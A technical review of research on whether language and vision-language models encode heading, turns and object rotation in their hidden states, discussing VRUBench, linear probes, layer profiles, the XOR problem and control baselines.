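# Do language and vision-language models encode heading and rotation in their hidden states?

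## Heading, rotation and how they are read from a model's layers

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. Both compute long lists of numbers, called activations, as they process their input. Researchers test whether these activations encode directions and angles, such as which way an observer faces after several turns or how far an object has rotated between two photographs. They do this with probes, small classifiers trained on the activations while the model stays fixed. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

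*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short texts from a benchmark named VRUBench. For example, you stand in a room and see an avocado, turn right by 270° and see a router, then turn left by 90°. The model must say what you see now. You are facing 180° clockwise from where you started, and the text doesn't describe anything in that direction, so the correct answer is "unknown". The model never has to state the angle. It might represent the 180° and still name the wrong object, or answer correctly without representing it, so its answers alone don't show what its activations contain.

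The arithmetic behind the example is simple. Let *s* be +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, and let *θ* be the angle of the turn. After *n* turns the heading is

*h*ₙ = (*h*₀ + *s*₁*θ*₁ + *s*₂*θ*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*θ*ₙ) mod 360°,

where "mod 360°" means that whole circles drop out. A longer item from the same benchmark goes right 270°, left 90°, right 0°, right 180°, right 270°. The running headings are 270°, 180°, 180°, 0° and 270°: the fourth turn completes a circle and brings the avocado back into view, and the fifth brings back the router. Since the rule is a sum, the order of the turns has no effect on where the observer ends up.

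### Four things that go by the name of orientation

Research papers use "orientation" for several quantities, and conflating them causes much confusion. Heading is the direction the observer faces, measured from a fixed starting direction. A turn is one change of heading, to the left or right by some angle, so the current heading depends on every turn so far.

An object's orientation can change while the observer stands still. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, rotated pictures, or patches within them, in the image plane. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, used photographs of products on a turntable, where the object rotates about its vertical axis (azimuth rotation) and surfaces appear that the first view did not show. For two views at azimuths *a*₁ and *a*₂, they define the rotation as the smaller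 of |*a*₁ − *a*₂| and 360° − |*a*₁ − *a*₂|. This number never exceeds 180° and does not include direction, so even a perfect reading of it would not show whether the object turned left or right.

A bearing is the direction from a present position to a goal. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a network trained on random walks through the street map of Manhattan, in which every move is a compass direction such as N or SW. The input thus states the direction of travel outright, and nobody has to add up turns. What the network has to work out is the direction from the current intersection to the destination, and that depends on two positions. Other work measures bearing from the way the agent faces. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) describes an agent whose output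 is the direction of the route relative to its heading, in 24 bins of 15°. In this form the bearing is simply the turn to make next: goal bearing minus heading, modulo 360°. (That system counts left as positive, the reverse of the convention above. Signs have to be checked before anyone compares angles across studies.)

A model that succeeds on one of these quantities may fail on another, because they require different inputs and computations. The words "right" and "270" are enough to identify the latest turn. Heading also requires the earlier turns and a running sum. Object orientation requires fine visual detail but no history of the observer. Bearing requires a location, which turns alone don't supply. Accuracy can also differ between questions about the same quantity. Wang and colleagues found that 12 vision-language models averaged 87.8% accuracy at telling whether an object had rotated,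 but only 40.5% at classifying the rotation as small, medium or large, where guessing would give 33.3%.

### From words and pixels to hidden states

The networks in question are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer *ℓ* as

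*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update,

where *h* now stands for a hidden state. Each layer adds to what is already there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward part transforms the information already in each token's hidden state. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head compares a vector computed at the current token with vectors computed at earlier tokens, then adds a weighted blend of the earlier tokens' contents to the current hidden state.

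The hidden state at the end of "Turn to the right by 270 degrees" therefore cannot contain information about a turn that comes later in the text. The state at the end of the second instruction can contain information about both turns if some attention head has copied information about the first one there. A head at a given layer also reads only hidden states of the same depth, so a network that added the turns one after another, passing each new heading to the next instruction, would need at least one more layer per turn. A network could avoid this by gathering all the turns at the last token and summing them there.

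Many of the studies use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its language model has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) counts 28 attention heads in each layer, 784 in all. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,152 heads.

In Qwen2.5-VL, a picture passes through a vision encoder and a projector before it reaches the language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers, and passes these vectors through 32 layers. The projector, which Qwen's engineers call the merger, then joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps them, through a small two-layer network, to one vector of the language model's width. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels thus yields 256 patches and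 then 64 visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the language model then processes these vectors like those of any other token. When the prompt is pure text, as in VRUBench, the encoder and the projector contribute nothing, so a probe tests only the language model inside the vision-language model.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepStack, which adds features from three levels of the vision encoder to the hidden states after the first three language-model layers. If a probe for a visual angle becomes more accurate over those layers, the improvement may come from the added encoder features rather than from reasoning by the language model.

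Whether a researcher finds an angle depends as much on where they take the reading as on the model. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes readings at four places: the projector's output for an object, the same visual tokens inside the language model, the token that names the object in the question, and the last token before the answer. An angle may be present in the projector's output but missing from the last token.

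### The linear probe, step by step

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can be put in many places at once without changing what they measure.

In the VRUBench study, Yang, Jian and colleagues ran each text through a model and collected the hidden state at every layer for one token position, the line break that closes each turn instruction. They gave the same vectors different labels for each probe. In the avocado example, the two vectors are labelled "right" and "left" for the side of the turn, 270° and 90° for the angle, and 270° and 180° for the heading. For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector and scored it on test data not used in training. The layer profile is a plot of these scores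 from the first layer to the last.

For *K* possible labels and a hidden state *h* of *d* numbers, a linear classifier computes

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

The matrix *W* has one row of *d* weights for each label. Multiplying a row by the hidden state and adding that label's offset from *b* gives the label's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. To distinguish four headings in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it needs 4 × 3,584 weights and 4 offsets, or 14,340 numbers. With that many, a probe can fit accidental patterns in the training examples, so it needs to be tested on held-out data.

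Studies differ in how much they hold out for testing. Yang, Yin and colleagues test on objects that never occur in the probe's training questions, and Wang and colleagues also use different objects for training and testing. Gopinath and colleagues train and test within each set of images, so their test items show familiar scenes at unfamiliar angles. This is a reasonable test of whether the encoding varies with angle when everything else is constant, but a weaker test of whether one rule for reading the angle would work on a new picture.

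Yang, Jian and colleagues restricted the classifier to a weighted sum because a more flexible probe might do the spatial computation itself, in which case its success would reflect the probe rather than the model. They also tried small neural networks as probes and obtained higher accuracies with the same pattern across layers. However, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses, a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

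The same caution applies to layer profiles. Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they list. No layer can add information about the picture that was missing from the layer before it, so the error fell because the category became easier to read. In a transformer, a probe usually looks at one token position, and attention can bring new information to that position. A rising profile may therefore mean that information has arrived from elsewhere in the text or that the network has made it easier to read, and the profile alone does not show which. Likewise, a falling profile may mean that later layers have overwritten the information or changed its form.

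### Angles as targets

When there are only a few possible directions, a probe can treat them as separate labels, as the VRUBench probes do with their four headings. Continuous angles are harder to handle because 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart but differ by 358 as plain numbers. A regressor (a probe that predicts a number) would have to jump from one end of its range to the other as the direction crosses zero. A prediction midway between the two values would be near 180°, which is the opposite direction.

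The usual remedy is to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, which together give a point on a circle of radius one. The cosines of 359° and 1° are equal and their sines are −0.017 and +0.017, so the two targets are nearly identical. Gopinath and colleagues trained a separate ridge regressor for each coordinate (ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights). The two predictions together determine the angle. Errors should also be measured along the shorter arc between the predicted and true angles.

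### Why side and angle have to be combined

The heading rule requires multiplication as well as addition, because the side of a turn (left or right) determines the sign that multiplies its angle. Four single turns from a starting heading of 0° show the difficulty.

| Turn | Signed angle | Heading | Sine of heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90° | +90° | 90° | +1 |
| Right 270° | +270° | 270° | −1 |
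| Left 90° | −90° | 270° | −1 |
| Left 270° | −270° | 90° | +1 |

Neither the side nor the angle of a turn determines the resulting heading on its own. "Right" leads to 90° in one case and 270° in the other, as does "left", and the same holds for each angle. Suppose a hidden state contains the side and the angle as two separate features that add up. A linear probe that distinguishes heading 90° from heading 270° then computes a score by adding a contribution from the side, one from the angle and a constant. Let a positive score mean 90° and a negative score 270°. The two turns that lead to 90° use each side once and each angle once, and so do the two that lead to 270°, so both pairs must have the same total score. To classify all four turns correctly, the probe would need a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, so it can get at most three right.

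Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR. The sine and cosine form does not avoid it. For a turn from 0°, the cosine of the heading is cos *θ* whatever the side, and the sine is *s* × sin *θ*, a product. With later turns there are more products, since the sine of a sum of two angles is sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*. (Turns of 0°, 180° and 360° are harmless: either side gives the same heading.)

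So when a linear probe gets all four cases right at some layer, the network has already combined side and angle by that layer, rather than only keeping them as separate additive features. Some brain cells also respond to nonlinear mixtures of features, and Jiang and Song (2023), in a chapter of *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, explain how such mixtures let a linear readout separate cases that it otherwise could not. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that XOR combinations of input features are commonly readable in artificial networks. In that paper's own toy network, reading an XOR requires much larger weights than reading a single feature, so a probe with a weight penalty will tend to favour the single feature.

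However, this combination can happen without any learning. Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small digit-recognition network before training, when its weights were random. A good probe score for heading must therefore be compared with controls, including an untrained network, before it counts as evidence that the model learned to represent it.

### Decodable and used

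A probe that passes such controls shows that a heading is decodable, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this gap arises because researchers train the probe after the model, for a different task, and without reference to what the model goes on to predict. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not represent the word. Neural networks differ from the pond in that their later layers compute with the hidden states, but the comparison still shows that information can be decodable without being represented. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still say that researchers have to be careful when inferring that a model uses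 information because it is present.

Experiments also show a gap between what probes can read from a model's hidden states and what affects its answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In middle layers, swapping the hidden states of the objects' tokens changed the network's answer, though probes found little there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from these tokens, but swapping their hidden states no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, splitting the probe's input into many learned features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the outputs, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%.

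A probe can read rotation from a model's vision encoder much more accurately than the full model can report it. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), a linear probe on the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B identifies which of nine angles a handwritten character has been rotated by with 83.3% accuracy, where chance is 11.1%. The full model scores 50.72% on a different rotation task that uses characters from the same collection. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't measure exactly how much information the model fails to use, but the model's low score is unlikely to result from the encoder discarding the angle.

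To show that a model uses a direction encoded in its activations, one has to change the activations and observe the output. Beckmann and colleagues did this in their Manhattan network for bearing, the direction to the goal. They decoded bearing most accurately at layer 16 of 48, with a median error of 18.1°. When they changed the part of the activations that encodes bearing to represent a direction they chose, the simulated taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves. When they deleted that part, the taxi still made legal moves but had severe trouble reaching distant destinations.

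## Layer-by-layer probes of turns described in text

VRUBench, the benchmark behind the avocado example, provides most of the evidence on whether models track heading from words alone. Yang, Jian and colleagues generated its 19,591 items by simulation. An observer stands in a room, sees one object, and then turns left or right two to five times, by 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360° each time. The program picks an object for each new view at random from a list of 100 indoor objects, and the text repeats that object if a turn leads back to the same view. After the last turn, the model has to name the object in view, or answer "unknown" if the observer has not faced that way before. The benchmark has 4,614 items with two turns, 4,977 with three, and 5,000 each with four and five. Because all angles are multiples of 90°, neighbouring views never overlap and the observer can only face four ways.

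In one four-turn item, the observer starts facing a plate (heading 0°). The observer turns left by 90° and sees a faucet (heading 270°), then turns right by 180° and sees a wardrobe (heading 90°). A left turn of 360° leaves the wardrobe in view, and a final left turn of 90° brings the heading back to 0°. The correct answer is the plate, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown". It also failed an item whose last turn is 0°, where it only had to name the object already in view, a receiver. It answered "clock", the object behind the observer.

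### Scores with and without written reasoning

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. In the direct setting, a model could produce at most five tokens, and only the first counted as its answer. Some of the newer models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before they answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten of the models and for people.

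| | Direct, 2 turns | Direct, 5 turns | Direct, all items | Reasoning, 2 turns | Reasoning, 5 turns | Reasoning, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 5.4 | 25.6 | 18.9 | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 33.3 | 41.9 | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.6 | 62.3 | 72.8 | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 43.6 | 41.0 | 72.0 | 40.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 | 25.5 | 37.6 | | | |
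| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3 | 44.2 | 48.7 | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.3 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 85.6 | 50.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.2 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 93.2 | 76.7 | 86.3 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | | | |

The human figure comes from twenty master's students who answered 1,000 items each, two students to an item, without a single mistake.

The direct scores are low, but reasoning can raise them. When Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from 2025, can reason first, its score rises from 70.0% to 96.6% and falls only about two points between two-turn and five-turn items. But reasoning lowers Qwen3-32B's score on five-turn items from 56.2% to 39.3%. The cap of 1,024 tokens may account for part of this drop, since the software ends the reasoning at that point even if the model hasn't finished.

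In one sample of the written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B labels the starting direction 0° and works out each new heading as a sum: 0 + 180 = 180, then 180 − 180 = 0. Once the model has written a heading down, it can read it back from its own text, so its hidden states no longer need to carry the sum from turn to turn. In another sample, the same model correctly works out that the last turn leaves the observer facing south (it had called the previous direction east). The text names no object there, so the correct answer is "unknown", but the model guesses "heater".

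A model can also get a fair score in the direct setting without tracking anything, by always answering "unknown". That answer is correct whenever the last view is new. If the simulation draws every side and angle with equal probability, this happens in about 48% of two-turn items, 38% of three-turn items, 31% of four-turn items and 25% of five-turn items, or about 35% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 52.7%, 40.0%, 33.4% and 25.5% on these groups, so it may be doing little more than answering "unknown". Qwen2.5-VL-7B does better on the longer items, but it too answers "unknown" to 65.8% of the questions, nearly twice as often as it should.

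### Questions about compass directions

Other behavioural tests ask about north, south, east and west. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) gave 28 models 5,760 questions built from six templates. In one template, somebody walks south along a lake's eastern shore, and the model has to say which direction the lake is in (west). The answer is always one of eight directions, so guessing would score 12.5%. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 92%, and the best model they ran on a laptop reached 41%. Accuracy changed when they replaced walking with unicycling, or "he" with "she", although neither affects the answer.

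A model can answer these questions without using the walker's heading. If the walker is on the east shore of a lake, the lake is to the west whichever way they walk. One template adds that the walker turns around and heads back, which doesn't change the answer either. Cohn and Blackwell therefore measured something closer to the bearing of an object from a described place, with the walker's heading as a distraction. The models had most trouble with a template about a road, where o1 scored only 55%. GPT-4.5 preview got every road question wrong and every other question right. In 91% of its road answers, it was off by 90° because it gave a direction in which the road runs. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that GPT-4.5 preview's training data included their benchmark.

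In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on about 78% of the questions in this benchmark. The model answered 4.38% of the questions correctly before training, and afterwards it answered all of the remaining ones correctly. They then withheld parts of the training data to find out what the model had learned. A model trained only on the basic lake template did almost perfectly on the other lake template and on the park and road templates, but it scored 0% on the two templates about the sea around an island because it gave the opposite direction every time. When the training prompts never mentioned north-east or south-west, accuracy on questions with those directions was 33.33%. Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the model matches sentence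 patterns. They tested how the model generalises but did not examine its activations.

Changes of viewpoint seem harder for models than compass relations. According to *SpatialText* (2026), a text-only benchmark, models reason well within a fixed, global frame of reference but fail systematically when they must convert a scene to an observer's point of view. A heading probe tests this kind of conversion using the model's hidden states instead of its answers.

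### Side, angle and heading after each turn

Yang and colleagues ran their probes in the direct setting, where the model has no written reasoning to use. Each probe read the hidden state at the line break after each turn. The side probe chose between two classes, the angle probe among five and the heading probe among four. They trained each probe three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. The angle probe treats 0° and 360° as different classes, although both leave the observer facing the same way, so it tests for the number in the text rather than the resulting rotation.

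Probes for the turn's side and angle exceeded 99% accuracy in most layers of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is unsurprising, since the instruction states both and attention only has to copy them forward a few tokens.

Heading was much harder to predict, and probes did not reach high accuracy at any layer of either model. They did better overall on Qwen2.5-VL-7B than on LLaMA2-7B-chat, which had no training on images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rises gradually over layers 1 to 20 and falls over layers 21 to 28. Yang and colleagues plot these results without giving numerical values, so it is hard to say how strong the encoding is. The baseline for comparison is about 30%, the accuracy of a probe that always predicts 0°. This is higher than the 25% expected from four equal classes because turns of 0° and 360° both leave the observer at the starting heading.

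Each curve also averages over all the turns, even though the heading depends on one more instruction after each turn. A model that was accurate after the first turn but not after later ones could have the same average as one that was moderately accurate throughout.

Results for LLaMA3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B were consistent with those for the first two models. The probes therefore cover six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but not Qwen3-VL-32B or Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best scores with reasoning.

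Yang and colleagues also tried small neural networks as probes. These scored higher than the linear probes on both LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had the higher score of the two models. Some of the extra accuracy may come from computation in the probe itself. Side and angle can be decoded almost perfectly from the hidden state at the line break, and a neural network, unlike a linear probe, could combine them to compute the heading after the first turn.

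### The three-stage account

Yang and colleagues infer from the probes and from experiments on individual attention heads that the models process a turn in three stages. First, the shallow layers, sometimes a single one, gather the direction and angle of each turn. The early and middle layers then combine these into a heading. In the last layers, a small number of attention heads select among the candidate answers while the heading fades from the hidden states. On this account, the models answer badly because the late heads fail to connect the heading with the corresponding object.

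The probes support the first stage well, but the second less well. Accuracy never becomes high, and its rise across layers could reflect either a gradual calculation or information about earlier turns arriving through attention. If the heading is only partly encoded by layer 20, some wrong answers may come from a wrong heading rather than a failure to connect the heading with an object.

Yang and colleagues probed only the line breaks, which may explain the third stage. The model selects its answer at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the final line break. In every item, the word that follows each line break is "Observation". Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so the heading might fade at the line breaks because the next word is the same for all headings. That would happen even if the model could easily select an answer. A probe at the last token would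 show whether the heading is present where the model selects its answer.

### Position in grids and written walks

Probes for position give stronger results than probes for heading, and they help to interpret the layer profile. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama models steer an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid by choosing among up, down, left and right. These directions are fixed on the grid, so the agent has no heading and the study provides no evidence about how models encode heading. Martorell presented the same situation in six formats, of which two gave coordinates, two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two used prose.

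Martorell trained a linear regression at each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B to predict which cells held the agent and the goal. At every layer, the regression did better than a control with shuffled data. For inputs written as coordinates or prose, the fit peaked around layer 5, dipped, and recovered slightly in the final layers. For drawn grids, it peaked around layer 10 and then declined steadily.

The difference between formats makes sense if the layer profile reflects how much the model has to work out from the text. Coordinates and prose give the position directly, much as a VRUBench instruction gives the side and angle. In a drawn grid, the model has to work out the position from the layout, and the peak comes later. A heading after several turns takes even more work, and its peak in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is around layer 20 of 28. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and prompts differ.

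The regression probes for position did much worse on formats they were not trained on, though the drop was smaller between two formats of the same kind, such as the two with coordinates. Even at the last layer, where transfer was better than average, only probes tested on their own format clearly beat the control. High accuracy within one format therefore does not show that the model has a general map of the grid. VRUBench uses a single wording throughout, and its probes have not been tested for transfer between formats.

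Martorell also looked for single units (individual numbers within the hidden states) that behaved the same way in all six formats. In every format, 448 units correlated with the agent's horizontal coordinate, 258 with its vertical coordinate, and 373 with whether it stood at the edge. No unit did so for a particular cell. Another 286, mostly in layers 12 to 22, correlated with whether the chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 in a shuffled control. This last group comes closest to representing direction, since whether a move is correct depends on where the goal lies relative to the agent. When Martorell silenced these 286 units, the success rate fell only from 59% to 55%, so the model can evidently perform almost as well without them.

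*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using the 250 "navigate" items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each item lists a series of moves and asks whether the walker ends up back at the start. A simulator replayed the moves to produce exact labels. Linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the walker finished ahead of or behind the starting point with 82.5% to 90.4% accuracy across ten model configurations, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. They also predicted whether the total distance from the start was above the median, with 66% to 83% accuracy against a 50% baseline.

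These numbers may be weaker evidence that a model follows the walk than they seem, because the ahead-or-behind probe peaked so early. In eight of the ten configurations, it worked best at the embedding layer, where a model has only looked up a vector for each token. This is odd, because the probe reads the last token, whose own embedding cannot contain the moves. The layer may include a first round of attention. Even so, such an early peak suggests that the probe picks up the wording of the instructions rather than a step-by-step simulation. The distance probe peaked in late layers, as expected for something that takes longer to compute.

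Probes on Emu3-Chat had the highest ahead-or-behind accuracy, 90.4%, but the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer that its hidden states contain the information but the model doesn't use it. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%, so a score this low also suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

### A null result for heading

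In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for both position and heading in the same models and found only position. To test heading, they wrote items that give a starting direction, which varied, and a list of two to ten turns. For example, an observer who starts facing north and turns right, left, around and right again ends up facing west. The model chose among four directions by answering with a single letter. In each of English, Chinese and Arabic, they made 2,000 items for training the probes and 200 for testing. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

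An and colleagues used a linear regression as the probe to predict the cosine and sine of the final heading, and scored it with *R*², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Across three models and three languages, the best layer's *R*² was always within 0.011 of zero. In six of the nine cases the best layer was layer 0, before the network has computed anything, which is consistent with picking the highest of many chance values.

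The answers were no better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23% to 28%, where guessing gives 25%, and its wrong answers tended to be common words such as "north" and "east". Llama-3-8B scored 2% to 3%, so far below chance that it must usually have failed to produce a valid letter.

With the same amount of data, the probes did find position. The best *R*² in English for the final coordinates of a point moved by written commands was 0.40 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 0.39 for Llama-3-8B. For the relative position of two objects, it was 0.37 and 0.38. So the method works in these models, and the failure is specific to heading. An and colleagues conclude that the models do not appear to have heading as a variable they can manipulate.

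The paper's layer numbers are less reliable. In the results table, the peak for coordinates in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B is at layer 20, but the text reports a lower peak near layer 16. The table also lists layer 31 as the best layer of the base version, although Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. These errors do not affect the near-zero values for heading, which recur in every model and language.

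This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who reported that heading emerges in the middle layers. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, but the amount of data might explain some of it. VRUBench contains about 69,000 turn instructions, each yielding a hidden state, and a weak signal that is detectable with that many examples can go undetected with 2,000.

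The tasks also differ in whether a probe can get partial credit without summing the turns. In the items by An and colleagues, replacing any single "left" with "right" reverses the final heading, whatever the other turns are. A probe that could read the starting direction and each turn, but not their sum, would therefore score almost exactly zero. In VRUBench, the starting heading is always 0° and many of the probed states follow the first turn, so a probe can get partial credit from the direction and angle of the latest turn alone.

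The two findings are thus compatible if models of this size encode each turn but seldom add the turns up within a single pass. The rise over 20 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B may still reflect some real addition. Scoring the VRUBench heading probe separately after the first and fifth turns would help settle whether it does, because by the fifth turn the latest instruction alone should add almost nothing to the probe's score, while the probe could still read a running sum.

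## Other explanations of the text-only results

Each heading curve in the VRUBench study shows the accuracy at each layer, averaged over all turns. Yang and colleagues compared the curves across models, but not with a random-label control or an untrained network, and they didn't split the accuracy by turn. Several processes simpler than adding up turns could produce similar curves. The simulation's rules are simple enough that the accuracy of some of these processes can be calculated. These calculations, and the interpretations of the curves based on them, are inferences from the benchmark's design, not findings of the study.

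### What the words already give away

The 99% accuracy for side and angle shows only that attention copies words to the line break. The line break has the same embedding in every item, so before the first layer a probe's accuracy should be at chance, about 50% for side and 20% for angle. After the copying, accuracy would presumably be just as high for the colour in "Paint the door red", so the 99% isn't evidence that the model represents a rotation.

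One control would be to train the probe on the sum of the input embeddings of the words in each instruction, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from the words alone. "Left" and "right" have different embeddings, and so do the numbers, so this probe should come close to 100% for side and angle without using the network's layers. The baseline is more useful for heading, because a sum of embeddings keeps side and angle as separate features, which a linear probe can't fully combine into a heading. Higher accuracy on the hidden states would therefore mean that the layers had added something.

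The other control is an untrained copy of the model. Even with random weights, attention heads blend earlier tokens into the state at the line break, and feed-forward layers mix features nonlinearly. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered significant information from random features. If probes on an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scored 99% for side and angle, the trained model's scores would not be evidence of learning. For heading, only the gap between the trained and untrained curves could be attributed to training.

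### Guessing from the latest turn

A probe can often get the heading right from the latest turn alone. After the first turn, that turn is enough to determine the heading. After later turns, a probe with access only to the latest turn can do no better than predict the heading that turn would produce from the starting direction.

Suppose that all ten instructions (two sides, five angles) are equally likely. Four of them, the turns of 0° and 360°, leave the heading as it was, and two each change it by 90°, 180° and 270°. The chance of facing the starting direction after *n* turns is then

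*P*(*n*) = 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/5)ⁿ.

This probability is 40% after one turn, 28% after two and close to 25% from then on. A probe that reads only the latest turn is right after turn *n* with probability *P*(*n* − 1), the probability that its assumption holds. The table gives the expected accuracies in per cent.

| What the probe uses | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | All turns pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
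| Nothing (always answers 0°) | 40 | 28 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 30 |
| Angle of the latest turn, not its side | 80 | 36 | 27.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 44 |
| Angle and side of the latest turn | 100 | 40 | 28 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 51 |

The pooled figures are high because 57% of the roughly 69,000 hidden states follow a first or second turn. A heading curve that peaked at 50% would therefore require no memory of earlier turns. Even the gradual rise across layers would fit, since the network has to combine side and angle before a linear probe can fully separate right turns of 90° from left turns of 90°. (If the network kept them as separate features, a linear probe could reach at most about 48%.)

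The table also shows that if the probe is scored turn by turn, an accuracy well above 25% after the fifth turn would mean that the hidden state contains information from earlier in the text.

### Repeated objects

That earlier information need not be a sum of turns, because a repeated object also reveals the heading. If the avocado from the beginning has just reappeared, the observer must be facing the starting direction again, and the next turn alone gives the new heading. A probe that could use only the latest turn and whether the last object named is also the first would be right 60% of the time after the second turn, 50% after the fifth, and 67% over all turns. Using matches with other views as well would raise these figures.

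A model can also answer correctly by matching repeated text. The five-turn avocado item starts with the avocado in view, and a right turn of 270° then reveals a router. The item ends with the avocado in view again and another right turn of 270°. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "router", but it could have copied the word that followed the same two lines the first time. The published three-turn and four-turn examples contain no such repetition, and the model got both wrong. Three items can't establish how the model works, but they show why a correct answer to a long item doesn't necessarily indicate good tracking.

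Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models use a shortcut of this sort. Their texts describe seven boxes and then operations in which objects are added, removed or moved. An instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" makes the model less likely to name the jar in connection with any box. This doesn't cause errors in the original benchmark, because each object is in only one box. They then wrote items in which the shortcut fails, for example by placing a hat in Box 3 and telling the model to remove it from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the hat as gone in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

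For headings, the cleanest control is to leave out the objects. An and colleagues did this in their lists of turns, and their probes could not decode heading. This is consistent with VRUBench probes benefiting from the objects, although the two studies differ in other ways. A researcher could also keep the objects and score only the histories in which none has recurred. In these, the observer never faces the starting direction just before the latest turn, so a probe that uses only that turn should be right a third of the time.

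### Control tasks for a list of turns

The usual test for whether a probe has learned the task by itself is a control task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can only predict them by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues still present this comparison as a standard check in their 2026 review.

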